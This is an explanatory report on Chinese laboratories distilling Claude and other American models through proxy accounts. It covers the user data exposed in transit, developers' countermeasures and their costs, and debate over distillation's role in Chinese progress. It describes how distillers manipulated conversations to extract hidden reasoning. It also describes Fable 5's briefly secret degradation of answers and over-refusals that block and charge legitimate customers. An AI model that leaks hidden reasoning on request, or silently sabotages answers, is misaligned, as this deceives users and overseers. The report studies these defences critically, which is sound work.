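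A student who uses a transfer station to finish an assignment has no plan to distil Claude, but the operator can still store the exchange and sell it. Uren calls such records a "by-product" of a profitable trade, and expects American efforts to disrupt that trade to have little effect while so many people are willing to pay for access. Qian says that when a developer closes an account, suppliers can have a replacement running within hours. Better screening for suspicious questions would not help much, because most of the questions are genuine.

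### What happened to users' data

The relays also harmed people who had no part in the dispute between the laboratories. Someone who typed a confidential question into Kimi had chosen to trust Moonshot, but Moonshot sent the question to Anthropic through a network of proxy accounts, whose operator could have kept a copy. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about this.

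Some of the material was highly sensitive. One Kimi user, an engineer working on an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company, revealed private code and working passwords from several businesses. Another, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded a Chinese technology company's plans for its main AI project, as well as working passwords for a Russian government database. It also forwarded requests from engineers who were building a tool for a Chinese police force to compare people's movements with police records.

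Anyone along the route who kept a working password could use it until the owner changed it, and an owner who doesn't know about the relay has no reason to change it. Not knowing about the relay also makes it hard for users to exercise their privacy rights, because they can't ask a company to delete information they don't know it has. The people in the Chengdu footage and the police records had even less say, since they had never used Kimi or DeepSeek.

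Xiaomi's stored sessions contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, but Anthropic had no indication that the sessions included Americans' data. Anthropic says such practices probably conflict with privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms of service.

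Anthropic's examples also show that its staff could examine the relayed material closely enough to guess a user's employer. Investigating misuse requires some examination of this kind, but the users had not agreed to let Anthropic read their work. A Chinese military contractor or a Russian defence agency would especially not want an American company to receive its work.

China's internet regulator took an interest in this part of Anthropic's report. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that it was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reports that the regulator summoned all seven laboratories, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned their staff. The regulator did not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic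 accused of by far the largest campaign but not of forwarding its customers' requests. By September 22, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly on the investigation, and the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

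## How developers try to stop it, and what that costs their customers

Distillers' requests often reach Claude through the same accounts as ordinary customers' questions, so nearly everything a developer does to stop distillation also affects those customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and giving customers easy access. Anthropic tightened its restrictions several times during 2026 and published some figures on their effect and their errors.

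### Checks, bans and shared warnings

In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because people creating fraudulent accounts most often used those routes. Stricter checks reduce the amount of cheap access that proxy services can resell, but they also require real students and new companies to prove more before they get access.

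Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that automatically score requests, to recognize attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning. Other tools look for accounts that act together. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that by October the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Resellers can replace a banned account within hours, so bans probably make collection slower and more expensive without ending it.

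OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation, as Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports. If one company finds a network of accounts, the others can look for it on their own platforms. Sharing could also spread mistakes, because if one company wrongly suspects a customer, the other two may as well.

### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

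Anthropic's more recent measures focus on Claude's reasoning traces. Encrypting the traces hadn't been enough, because Claude has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and distillers had found ways to make it print what it read.

They did this by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic responded with a check it calls preserved thinking. It tells customers that the API now verifies that a piece of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed.

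The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted version, Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. Established customers now have to complete the check too when they move to Fable 5.2.

Many honest developers edit conversations too. A long programming session can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the customer's software replaces the oldest messages with a summary. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Such software may now fail until its developers rewrite it. As a stopgap, they can let the API discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without it and may use many more output tokens, some of them to repeat reasoning the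 customer has already paid for.

Anthropic offers its own features for summarizing old messages and changing tools, and people who use Claude Code or the Claude website don't have to do anything. The work falls on companies that built their own software on the API. They also benefit, because leaving a conversation unchanged lets Anthropic reuse earlier computation, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

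On several newer Anthropic models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that reasoning later. This protects private information if a transcript leaks. It also makes a distiller's stored conversations less useful after Anthropic closes the account that collected them.

A related restriction stops reasoning from moving to a model with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that switches from Fable 5.2 to another model, such as Opus 5.5, loses Fable's reasoning, while one that switches to Fable 5.2 keeps the other model's reasoning. Zhipu's search for a less guarded teacher shows why Anthropic would want this. But some customers plan a task with an expensive model and leave the routine work to a cheaper one, which now has to start without the reasoning behind the plan.

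O'Shei, a software developer, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. When a model works on its own for a long time, its reasoning is often the first sign that it has gone wrong, and a user who can't read it may notice only after the model has deleted something. Summaries partly address this, but the customer has to trust that they include the warning sign. O'Shei concedes that even the full trace isn't fully reliable.

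### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* has separate refusal categories for requests that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning and for requests that could help someone develop a competing model. According to the page, harmless machine-learning work can trigger the second kind of refusal.

The rule on reasoning can also block honest customers' requests. Developers have long asked models to write out their thinking because it helps them find mistakes. Anthropic now tells developers to check their standing instructions and tool descriptions for such wording, which can trigger a refusal even if no user typed it. They may still ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of what Claude did. A developer who thinks a refusal is mistaken can send the request's ID to support.

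Customers also pay for some of these refusals. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before Claude has written anything if the reason is distillation, frontier model development or biology. In other categories, such as cybersecurity, an early block is free. The charge is meant to make repeated testing of the safeguards expensive. Anthropic says it chose the categories in which its classifiers produce the fewest false positives. This limits how often customers are charged unfairly, but those whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake still have to pay.

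### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

On October 12 Anthropic announced that its new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent, though it called the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These are the same result, since 10 to 100 times fewer is a reduction of 90 to 99 percent, and the "data" in the announcement means reasoning tokens.

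The figure therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect. The new methods protect hidden reasoning, but a distiller can also learn from the finished code that Claude shows every customer, or use Claude to grade a student's attempts. The methods would also do little about transcripts that a laboratory buys from an app, unless the transcripts contained reasoning. Developers have largely not worked out how to stop these kinds of collection.

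The remaining traces could still matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded a usable reasoning trace, for a total of about 15 million. A 99 percent cut would leave about 151,000 traces, and a 90 percent cut would leave about 1.5 million. DeepSeek trained its smaller reasoning models on 800,000 examples, which falls between those two figures, so there is a large practical difference between the two ends of Anthropic's range.

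Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If distillers switched to a method it didn't recognize, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount didn't. The company has reason to present its defences as effective, but it has given up revenue for them by turning away the trillions of tokens of paid traffic that Xu reported.

### OpenAI's and Google's defences

OpenAI ran into the same weakness as Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had been extracting protected reasoning since at least early July. The operators had manipulated conversations to make the model reproduce its hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

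OpenAI has since trained its models to resist such requests and put classifiers on both requests and answers. According to O'Shei, one classifier also checks the instructions a model sends to outside tools, since reasoning could leak there too. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic's API returns an error by default, which interrupts the customer's program but makes the cause easier to find.

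DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports on an internal OpenAI test that used six attacking models. In the test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

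These rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's result because Anthropic estimated how much real distillers obtained, while OpenAI measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked. A success rate of 0.9 percent would still give a distiller 900 traces from 100,000 attempts, nearly as many as the s1 researchers used. But OpenAI would have many chances to notice the attempts and close the accounts. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

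Google, which said it had largely thwarted the campaign against Gemini's reasoning, has given less detail about how its defences work.

In July, while OpenAI was urging Washington to act against distillation, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the problem also had a technical solution, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI's test results support this for hidden reasoning, but less so for the visible answers, which customers have to be able to read.

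### Honest requests among the blocked ones

Yang reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new safeguards below 0.1 percent and describes them as about as robust as the ones that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. If the rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 out of every million legitimate requests would fail.

How many of the blocked requests are honest depends on how common distillation is. Let $c$ be the share of all requests that come from distillers, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate. The honest share of blocked traffic is

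$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+d\,c}$$

The table assumes a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1 percent and, for illustration, a classifier that catches 90 percent of distillers' requests.

| Distillers' share of requests | Distillers' requests blocked, per million | Honest requests blocked, per million | Honest share of blocked requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
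| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but when distillation is rare, honest requests are so numerous that even a tiny error rate produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. Anthropic hasn't said what share of its traffic comes from distillers, so nobody outside the company can tell which row is closest to the truth.

A higher error rate makes the problem much worse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general detector, in which Claude checks each conversation for signs of misuse after responding. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, about 93 percent of the flagged ones would be harmless. That can be acceptable when flags only help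 decide which conversations a human reviews, but not when they block paying customers.

Even at 0.1 percent, automated work can run into trouble. If a program sends 300 requests to complete a task and each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 0.26$$

In practice, mistakes tend to fall repeatedly on the same customers, such as a company whose normal work resembles distillation, while most customers never experience one. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of how badly those customers are affected. Anthropic could reduce such errors by also considering evidence about the account, such as shared payment methods, before it acts.

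The false-positive rate also depends on which requests count as legitimate. If Anthropic counts every request from a suspicious network as distillation, then blocking a student on that network who only wanted help with an assignment doesn't count as a false positive.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The system card, a document on the new model's behaviour and safety tests, described a safeguard that customers would not be able to see, unlike an error message. If a customer asked for help with developing frontier language models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less effective.

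The software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage on his blog. According to the system card text he quotes, Anthropic could alter the customer's prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour), or fine-tune a small part of the model. The company argued that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break those terms.

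The safeguard against distillation was separate. The system card said that interventions against distillation attempts would be visible, like those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The two safeguards also look for different things. Someone who asks Fable how to design a training run for a large model may not intend to train a model on the answer, and a distiller may send only ordinary programming problems that never mention AI development.

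Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Those organizations could have a large share of their answers weakened. The share would be 30 percent if they made up 0.1 percent of customers, each sent an average number of requests, and together they accounted for all the affected traffic. It would be lower if they sent more requests than average, which seems likely for AI developers.

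Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. The secrecy was the main difficulty for researchers. Someone who got a poor answer from Fable might conclude that an idea doesn't work when the safeguard was at fault, and someone comparing models might publish a misleadingly low score for Fable. Neither would know to complain, so Anthropic would hear about fewer of its mistakes.

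Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the policy was backwards. He wrote that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier development, while everyone else should have access. Fortune (2026) reported his objection along with complaints that the safeguard would slow AI research.

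Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within days. It apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and told Fortune on June 10 that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic kept it, and by September was charging for some requests blocked under it.

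### Deliberately worse answers for distillers

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended something close to what Anthropic had just abandoned. In a joint advisory on distillation, they advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The advantage for developers is that distillers aren't alerted, as they would be by an error message, and keep paying for slightly worse answers that make poor training material.

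The agencies had only suspected distillers in mind, whereas Anthropic's approach with Fable covered everyone who asked about a subject. But the suspicion may be wrong, and an innocent customer couldn't see the mistake or appeal against it. Even when the suspicion is correct, altered answers can harm outsiders. Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, so subtly faulty code could have ended up in the systems of a company that didn't know about the arrangement. Altering answers is easier to justify as a response to a campaign that investigators have examined than as an automatic response to a classifier.

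Researchers have looked for ways to make answers less useful as training material without making them worse for a reader. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues change how the teacher picks each token. A teacher often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. Some may be worse for a student to learn from, and the method makes the teacher more likely to choose those.

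To find them, the developer uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the distiller's student. It calculates the direction $g$ in which a small change to the stand-in's weights $\theta$ would most increase its errors on a chosen task, such as mathematics. It then makes a second copy, changed by a small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. For each possible next token $t$, the developer compares the probabilities $q$ that the two copies give it:

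$$\Delta(t)=\frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(t)-\log q_{\theta}(t)}{\epsilon}$$

If the worse copy likes a token more than the original does, $\Delta(t)$ is positive, and training on that token would push the student towards the worse copy. The teacher, whose normal probability for the token is $p(t)$, then samples from

$$p'(t)\propto p(t)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(t)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. In an example with invented figures, the teacher is choosing a word to begin the next step of a proof.

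| Next word | Normal probability | $\lambda\Delta$ | New probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| so | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| then | 0.38 | 1 | 0.61 |
| cheese | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |

"Then" becomes more likely than "so", which makes the answer no worse for a reader. "Cheese" gets the same boost but stays improbable, because the method multiplies the teacher's own probabilities and the one for "cheese" is low. With a much larger $\lambda$, words like "cheese" would start to appear, so stronger protection eventually damages the answer for everyone.

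Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. The teacher had 7 billion weights, and the stand-in and the student had 3 billion each. The stand-in was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the developer did not need to know which model the distiller would train. Students learned much less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning by a teacher of similar accuracy. But these models are much smaller than frontier models, and the method requires two extra calculations with the stand-in for every token.

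Using this defense on all traffic would lower quality somewhat for every customer. Using it only on suspects would bring back the secrecy that people objected to in Fable. It is also less useful where the reasoning is already hidden, because only the answer remains, and customers care most about its quality.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

A watermark interferes less with the answers, but it can only reveal copying after it has happened. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" at each step. The teacher slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

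In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up some of this preference. They called the effect radioactivity, because the student carries a faint trace of the material it has been exposed to. To look for it, the developer examines $N$ tokens chosen by the suspected student and counts the green ones, $G$. If chance alone would make a share $\gamma$ of them green, the test statistic is

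$$z=\frac{G-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose a quarter of tokens would be green by chance, and 2,700 of the student's 10,000 tokens are green. That is only 200 more than expected, but $z$ is 4.6, and an excess that large would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. With 270 green tokens out of 1,000, the same proportion, the excess would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The developer therefore needs a lot of text and must avoid counting repeated phrases as new evidence.

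When Sander and colleagues had access to the student model's weights, they could detect the watermark even if only 5 percent of the fine-tuning text carried it. The probability of getting such a strong result by chance was below 1 in 100,000. This method suits the present dispute because several of the accused laboratories publish their models' weights. Detection is harder when the developer can only query the student.

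Researchers have since applied the idea behind antidistillation sampling to watermarks, using a stand-in student model to choose marks that a real student will learn more easily. In tests on common fine-tuning tasks, the method balanced the quality of the teacher's text and the ease of detection better than the best earlier one.

A watermark could supply the evidence of training that OpenAI lacked against DeepSeek in 2025, but it would not show whether the laboratory collected the text through fake accounts, bought it from a vendor or found it on public web pages. A developer could narrow this down by using a separate watermark key for a suspicious group of accounts. If the student model then carried that group's mark, ordinary web text would be a much less likely source, although an intermediary could still have resold the answers.

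## How much of Chinese progress depends on distillation

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of AI development at six Chinese companies, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and added that distilling American models made frontier models much faster and cheaper to build. In November a US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

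If the agencies are right, Chinese laboratories should fall far behind once American developers block their access. They should only lose some time and pay more for substitutes if distillation is one input among several. The scale of the campaigns doesn't show which is true, because a company may collect far more text than it can use.

### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

The official's remark appeared in a Reuters report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies developed software to automate the process,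 and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models.

In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained small Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating teams of AI agents on programming problems, and training a smaller model to make such plans itself. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appeals to teams because they pay for the answer to a hard question once and can then keep using it for training.

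Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into manufacturing, but that its documents don't tell companies to distil American models. A factory that wants a small model for one task could distil it from a Chinese model, so this policy is poor evidence that China depends on American ones.

Reuters wrote that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. The published examples fit that description. The student models were small, their skills were narrow, and GPT-4o was almost two years old by the time of the Meituan paper. The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence about the country's best models, because a laboratory that extracts Claude's reasoning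 through fake accounts is unlikely to describe this in a paper or a patent.

### Where a teacher's answers enter training

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued for the weaker claim throughout 2026. In the newsletter's *The distillation panic*, he accepts that some Chinese laboratories trick APIs into revealing more than they should, and thinks stopping them matters for the American lead. But he wrote in the newsletter in February that he wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in what these laboratories achieve after a model's initial training.

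Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mainly use a teacher model in supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it. At that point, roughly a million good examples can establish a model's initial behavior in a new field. The developer then has to produce and filter more data and train the model extensively with reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as laboratories spend more on reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounts for less of the final performance. He thinks distillation still helps most in fields where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics problems.

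Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Millidge points out that American laboratories also buy worked solutions, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor that pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories could hire experts too, but probably prefer models because they are cheaper and less trouble. If so, losing access to Claude would mainly raise their costs.

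Both men have some stake in the question, because Zyphra trains on other companies' models and Lambert's team used large amounts of model-written data for Olmo 3. But their account is consistent with DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, in which a model learned to reason without examples from a teacher model.

The timing of releases also casts doubt on one of the agencies' claims, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot therefore had at most six and a half weeks to use Fable 5's answers. K3's initial training was probably over or nearly over when Fable 5 came out, so the answers could have helped only in the last stages of training. Lambert thinks they probably had no effect.

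The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong model can grade each part of a student model's work. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert objected that a large final training run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and that having Fable grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. He added that a grader built for the task might work as well. Of the campaigns Anthropic counted, only Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges, was clearly large enough to grade that many attempts.

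But a laboratory doesn't have to send every attempt to Claude for grading. It could collect a few hundred thousand of Claude's grades, train its own grader on them and use that for the rest. Lambert himself suggests that DeepSeek's grading requests may have helped start an internal model, though he considered them too few to matter much. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks, which weakens that judgment.

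Lambert and Brand also noted that if distillation were enough, everyone could easily catch up with Zhipu's GLM models or Moonshot's Kimi K3 by distilling them. This is a good argument that copying alone doesn't produce a frontier model. But Zhipu and Moonshot may still have needed American teacher models, as well as strong base models, skilled engineers and a lot of computing power.

The obvious way to measure distillation's contribution would be to train the same base model twice, with and without answers from American models, and keep every later stage the same. Brand doubts that any laboratory will publish such an experiment, because the laboratory would have to reveal how it got the answers. Sokhansanj (2026) proposes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate how much distillation contributes before Congress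 adopts stronger measures.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Ho considers laboratories with a tenth of the computing power of the American leaders. For comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho guesses that distillation lets such a laboratory get by with several times less computing, but doesn't make up for the whole difference.

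Ho calls the evidence patchy. One of his examples is DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller Qwen models. This raised their scores on graduate-level science questions by as much as several times more initial training would have, and the gain on a mathematics test was equivalent to far more training than that. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method.

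Suppose the saving is threefold. Since a model's capabilities tend to rise with the logarithm of the computing power behind it, the share of a tenfold handicap that distillation removes is

$$\frac{\log 3}{\log 10}\approx 0.48$$

or about half. Half is a lot for a supplement, and rather little for the core of a company's development.

### What the counted exchanges could supply

The published exchange counts can at least show which stages of training the campaigns were large enough to supply with data. The main uncertainty is how many tokens each exchange contains. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the exchanges that Anthropic attributed in February to Moonshot and MiniMax.

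Much of that text could be repetition, because programming tools usually resend the conversation so far with each request. If a session has 50 exchanges and each adds 1,000 new tokens, the average exchange contains 25,500 tokens, but the whole session contains only 50,000 new tokens. The table therefore includes a lower assumption of 1,000 new tokens per exchange. It also assumes that the laboratory kept all the text, which is generous.

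| Campaign, with date of Anthropic's report | Exchanges | Billions of tokens at 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 23 | 230 | 575 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset for R1 had about 4.3 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's had 20 billion. Lambert considers a dataset ten times the size of Olmo's reasonable. Even under the lowest assumption, MiniMax had enough text for three datasets the size of R1's, and Alibaba had enough for seven the size of Olmo's. DeepSeek's February exchanges contained less text than one R1 dataset under every assumption, which supports Lambert's view that they had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

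None of the campaigns could have replaced a model's initial training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between about 1 percent and a quarter of that, depending on the assumed length of each exchange. A quarter would be a substantial addition, and Millidge says that text written by frontier models is especially useful when developers introduce it before fine-tuning. Distillation could therefore have played a larger role for Alibaba than Lambert describes.

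These totals don't measure quality, and training on more text from a better model doesn't always produce a better student model. According to Lambert, the best openly available fine-tuning dataset for reasoning still relies on QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried and failed to improve on the dataset by using stronger teacher models. Chinese laboratories may have succeeded, but they too would have had to do research to turn Claude's answers into a better model.

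### The gap on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. The table shows how far the best Chinese model was behind the best American one at five points in time. SCSP estimated the first three gaps from a chart of the index, and the last gap also comes from SCSP. The April figures are from Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Models compared | Gap in points |
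|---|---|---:|
| September 2023 | leading American and Chinese models | about 26 |
| January 2025 | leading American model and DeepSeek R1 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | leading American and Chinese models | about 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159) and Kimi K2.6 (152) | 8 |
| June and July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (163) and Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

Small changes in the gap don't mean much because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 156 to 167, which overlaps with its range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate five points is about four months of progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 until around the end of 2025, with a lag of between four and 14 months.

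The gap doesn't closely track the reported campaigns. It was smallest in January 2025 and had tripled by November, even though the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from at least mid-2025 and the activity they describe at Alibaba and MiniMax from late 2025. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing more, but the index can't show whether it did.

The gap then narrowed between April and July 2026, when Alibaba was sending Claude the most requests. But the model that narrowed it, K3, came from Moonshot, which had far fewer recorded exchanges. K3 was also much larger than its predecessors. Lambert and Brand suggest other reasons for Chinese progress. They believe Chinese laboratories have gained a lot of computing power through smuggled chips and data centres abroad. These laboratories also have fewer customers to serve, which frees more chips for training, and they have begun to buy more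 data from outside suppliers. SCSP, despite its concern about distillation, says that convergence "does not establish causation" and that benchmarks can't separate China's own advances from gains due to copying.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models depends on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Distillation could produce this difference, because a student model learns best what its developer asks the teacher model about, and developers know the public tests. Any other training aimed at public tests would have the same effect.

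Kimi K3's results are especially uneven. The Decoder reported that people comparing models' work on the visible parts of websites rated it above Fable 5 and every other model tested. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models came close to 90. One would expect this pattern from distillation, since coding was one of the skills Moonshot sought from Claude, but one would also expect it if Moonshot had put more of its own effort into coding. Imitation alone would not normally make a model better than the one it imitates.

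### The delays of November 2026

In autumn 2026, American developers made distillation harder. Anthropic introduced new checks, starting with accounts created since August 31. By its own early estimate, these left distillers with far less of Claude's reasoning. If Chinese laboratories depended mainly on this material, their next models should have been weaker as a result.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). By November 26 it hadn't done so. One source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason and that Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year. The safeguards would then account for only part of a delay of a month or two. The same source said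 that a new US rule on access to chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards would not be the cause of that further delay.

Moonshot's problem is computing power. The company expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), which also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3. Reuters' sources did not attribute this possible delay to safeguards against distillation. If the sources are right about both companies, losing foreign chips would delay Moonshot far longer than losing Claude's reasoning had so far delayed Zhipu.

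Both companies kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and Lambert discussed it on his podcast by October 25. On November 23, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. These releases count somewhat against the strong claim, but either model could have drawn on answers collected over the summer, before the restrictions.

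After OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report described in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The company evidently still finds the outputs of American models useful. But if Google's and Meta's models work nearly as well for distillation, a developer that protects its own model will slow Moonshot down only a little.

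So far, the only evidence that safeguards have slowed Chinese development is one anonymous account of one model, GLM-5.5. That model is about four times the size of the one behind GLM-5.4, and such a large increase can itself cause delays. Evidence from a longer period would be more informative, but the US chip rule took effect on November 19, less than twelve weeks after Anthropic began its new checks. If Chinese laboratories fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was restricted access to American models or to American chips.

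## What a developer could claim in court

A developer that catches a rival training on its model's answers can close the rival's accounts and could also sue. Henderson and Lemley (2024) wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that no AI developer had yet asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. Litigator Sarah Tishler wrote in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Beck Reed Riden, 2026) that she knew of no published decision on whether distillation through an API breaks trade secret law. The conclusions below are therefore predictions based on older cases, most of them about copying data from websites.

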